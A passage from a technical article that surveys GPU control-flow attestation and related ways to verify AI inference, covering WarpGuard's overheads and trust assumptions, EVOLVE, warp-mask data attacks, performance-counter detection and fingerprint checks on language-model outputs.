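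The eight AI models, which ran on Nvidia's TensorRT software, are closer to the intended use. Recording every block slowed them by a factor of 15.5 for ResNet-50, an image classifier, to 120 for YOLOv3-Tiny, an object detector. ResNet-50 still processed 20.5 images per second, but YOLOv3-Tiny processed only 0.22, so a robot relying on it would get one result every four and a half seconds.

Recording only the start of each function cut the slowdown to between 1.9 and 6.9 times, and ResNet-50 reached 82.1 images per second. This mode assumes that a diversion will show up at a function's start, but return-oriented programming can jump into the middle of a function and leave no record. The team calls the overhead moderate, which is true only of this faster, weaker mode.

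On CPUs, hardware that records jumps has cut the overhead of control-flow attestation to below 5%. The team knows of no public equivalent on Nvidia GPUs and proposes that future chips include either similar hardware or an engine that hashes the execution path on the GPU.

### Why it does not fit a cloud TEE unchanged

WarpGuard trusts the operating system, the GPU driver, the CUDA runtime and the prover. The operating system is the root of trust and authenticates the connection to the verifier. This is reasonable for a robot whose owner controls its software, but a hospital that rents a GPU would have to trust the party whose access confidential computing is meant to remove.

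Moving everything into a confidential virtual machine would solve part of the problem, because the CPU's report could then cover the guest operating system, the driver and the prover, and a remote user would know which software recorded the path. The records would have to travel over a connection that ends in that virtual machine. An attacker who broke out of the application into the guest operating system could still forge the records. The Jetson has no confidential mode, so the team did not test this arrangement.

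Two CPU designs show how to rely less on the operating system. *HPCCFA* (Pott, Wilke and colleagues, 2026) runs the program in one enclave and its checker in another. Trusted firmware counts events such as executed instructions, and the checker looks for an allowed path through the program that would produce exactly those counts. Until the checker finds one, the firmware blocks the memory through which the program could send data out. By design, the method never rejects a valid path, but it detected few attacks in long or complex stretches of code.

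*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield et al., 2026) presents EVOLVE, a system for checking that the requested model produced an output and that nothing else wrote to it. EVOLVE sends the program's indirect calls and nearly all its memory writes through a monitor in the firmware of an Intel TDX virtual machine. The CPU's report then contains measurements of the input and output, and flags that show whether the monitor detected a violation. A customer could use this report to check that a service did not quietly send a request to a smaller model.

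Requests took 1.07 times as long as normal with EVOLVE for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. EVOLVE runs without an operating system, but Nvidia's driver needs one, and EVOLVE cannot monitor what a GPU writes. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave GPUs to future work.

### Attacks that leave no forbidden step

WarpGuard does not cover code injection, although Guo and colleagues demonstrated it on Nvidia GPUs. Injected code would contain no recording instructions, so it would leave no records of its own. WarpGuard treats injection as a separate problem, which GPU makers could solve by preventing programs from executing writable memory. It also does not cover side channels or code generated at run time, which some AI frameworks use.

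Attacks that alter only data on the GPU are out of scope as well, and the team knew of no practical example. A month earlier, however, *Gerrymandering the Warp* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) had described a family of such attacks. For example, suppose each of the 32 threads in a warp checks one record, and the program accepts the batch only if every thread votes to approve. A mask in memory determines which threads' votes count. If an attacker removes the only thread that found a bad record from the mask, the vote passes. Every thread has still executed the expected instructions, so the execution path does not reveal the attack.

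Altered data of this kind changed the decision in all 102 of Santos-Grueiro's test cases. Recomputing the mask from a trusted source, or checking it just before the vote, kept the decision correct in all 102. The test kernels were written to rely on unprotected data, so the results show that the attack works but not how common such kernels are.

Santos-Grueiro also wrote a defence that shares the name *WarpGuard*. It applies control-flow integrity to compiled GPU programs, stopping a kernel before it makes a forbidden jump, but it does not give a remote verifier signed evidence. It checks each thread separately unless it can show that the whole warp will jump to the same place. This addresses the problem of a few diverted threads.

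This study also audited 125 compiled GPU programs and libraries and found that 86 had no returns or variable jumps for an attacker to redirect, often because the compiler had merged the functions. Its search of other developers' software found some suspicious patterns but no confirmed, naturally occurring bug that diverted a program. Preventing the memory errors would protect against both diverted paths and altered data. In *CuSafe*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues built a tool that detects these errors on ordinary Nvidia GPUs.

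### Evidence from counters and outputs

A verifier can also look for the effects of an attack without following the path. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reads the GPU's performance counters, which track events such as executed instructions and memory accesses, and compares the readings with those from trusted runs. Markers before and after each kernel let it compare one kernel at a time.

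| Attack | Attacks detected, on average | False alarms, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 96% | 9% |
| Skipping a layer of a neural network | 95% | 2% |
| Rowhammer | 100% | 4% |

Short kernels gave the worst results because the counters deliver too few readings. A quarter of one sorting program's normal runs set off an alarm. The H100's confidential mode also disables these counters. A version with the checker inside the GPU would keep the readings on the chip. In a simulation of an older GPU, it slowed programs by 4.6% on average. This version reports problems through the driver, so a remote user would still need a signed result from the GPU to learn of them.

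For language models, a verifier with its own copy of the model can rerun some of the work. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method in which the provider saves a short fingerprint of the model's internal values for each token. If a is the list of these values and P is a matrix that both sides generate from a shared random seed, the fingerprint is

f = Pa

The verifier computes its own fingerprint for the same text and compares the two fingerprints. This could expose altered weights, which control-flow attestation cannot detect, and it does not require trust in the provider's operating system.

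A matching fingerprint shows that the provider can reproduce the model's internal values for a text, but not that the model wrote it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that, with similar methods, a dishonest provider could write any text, run the promised model over it afterwards and save the fingerprints. Cryptographic proofs of the whole computation would be stronger evidence, but for models the size of Llama 2 they took hundreds to thousands of seconds per token.
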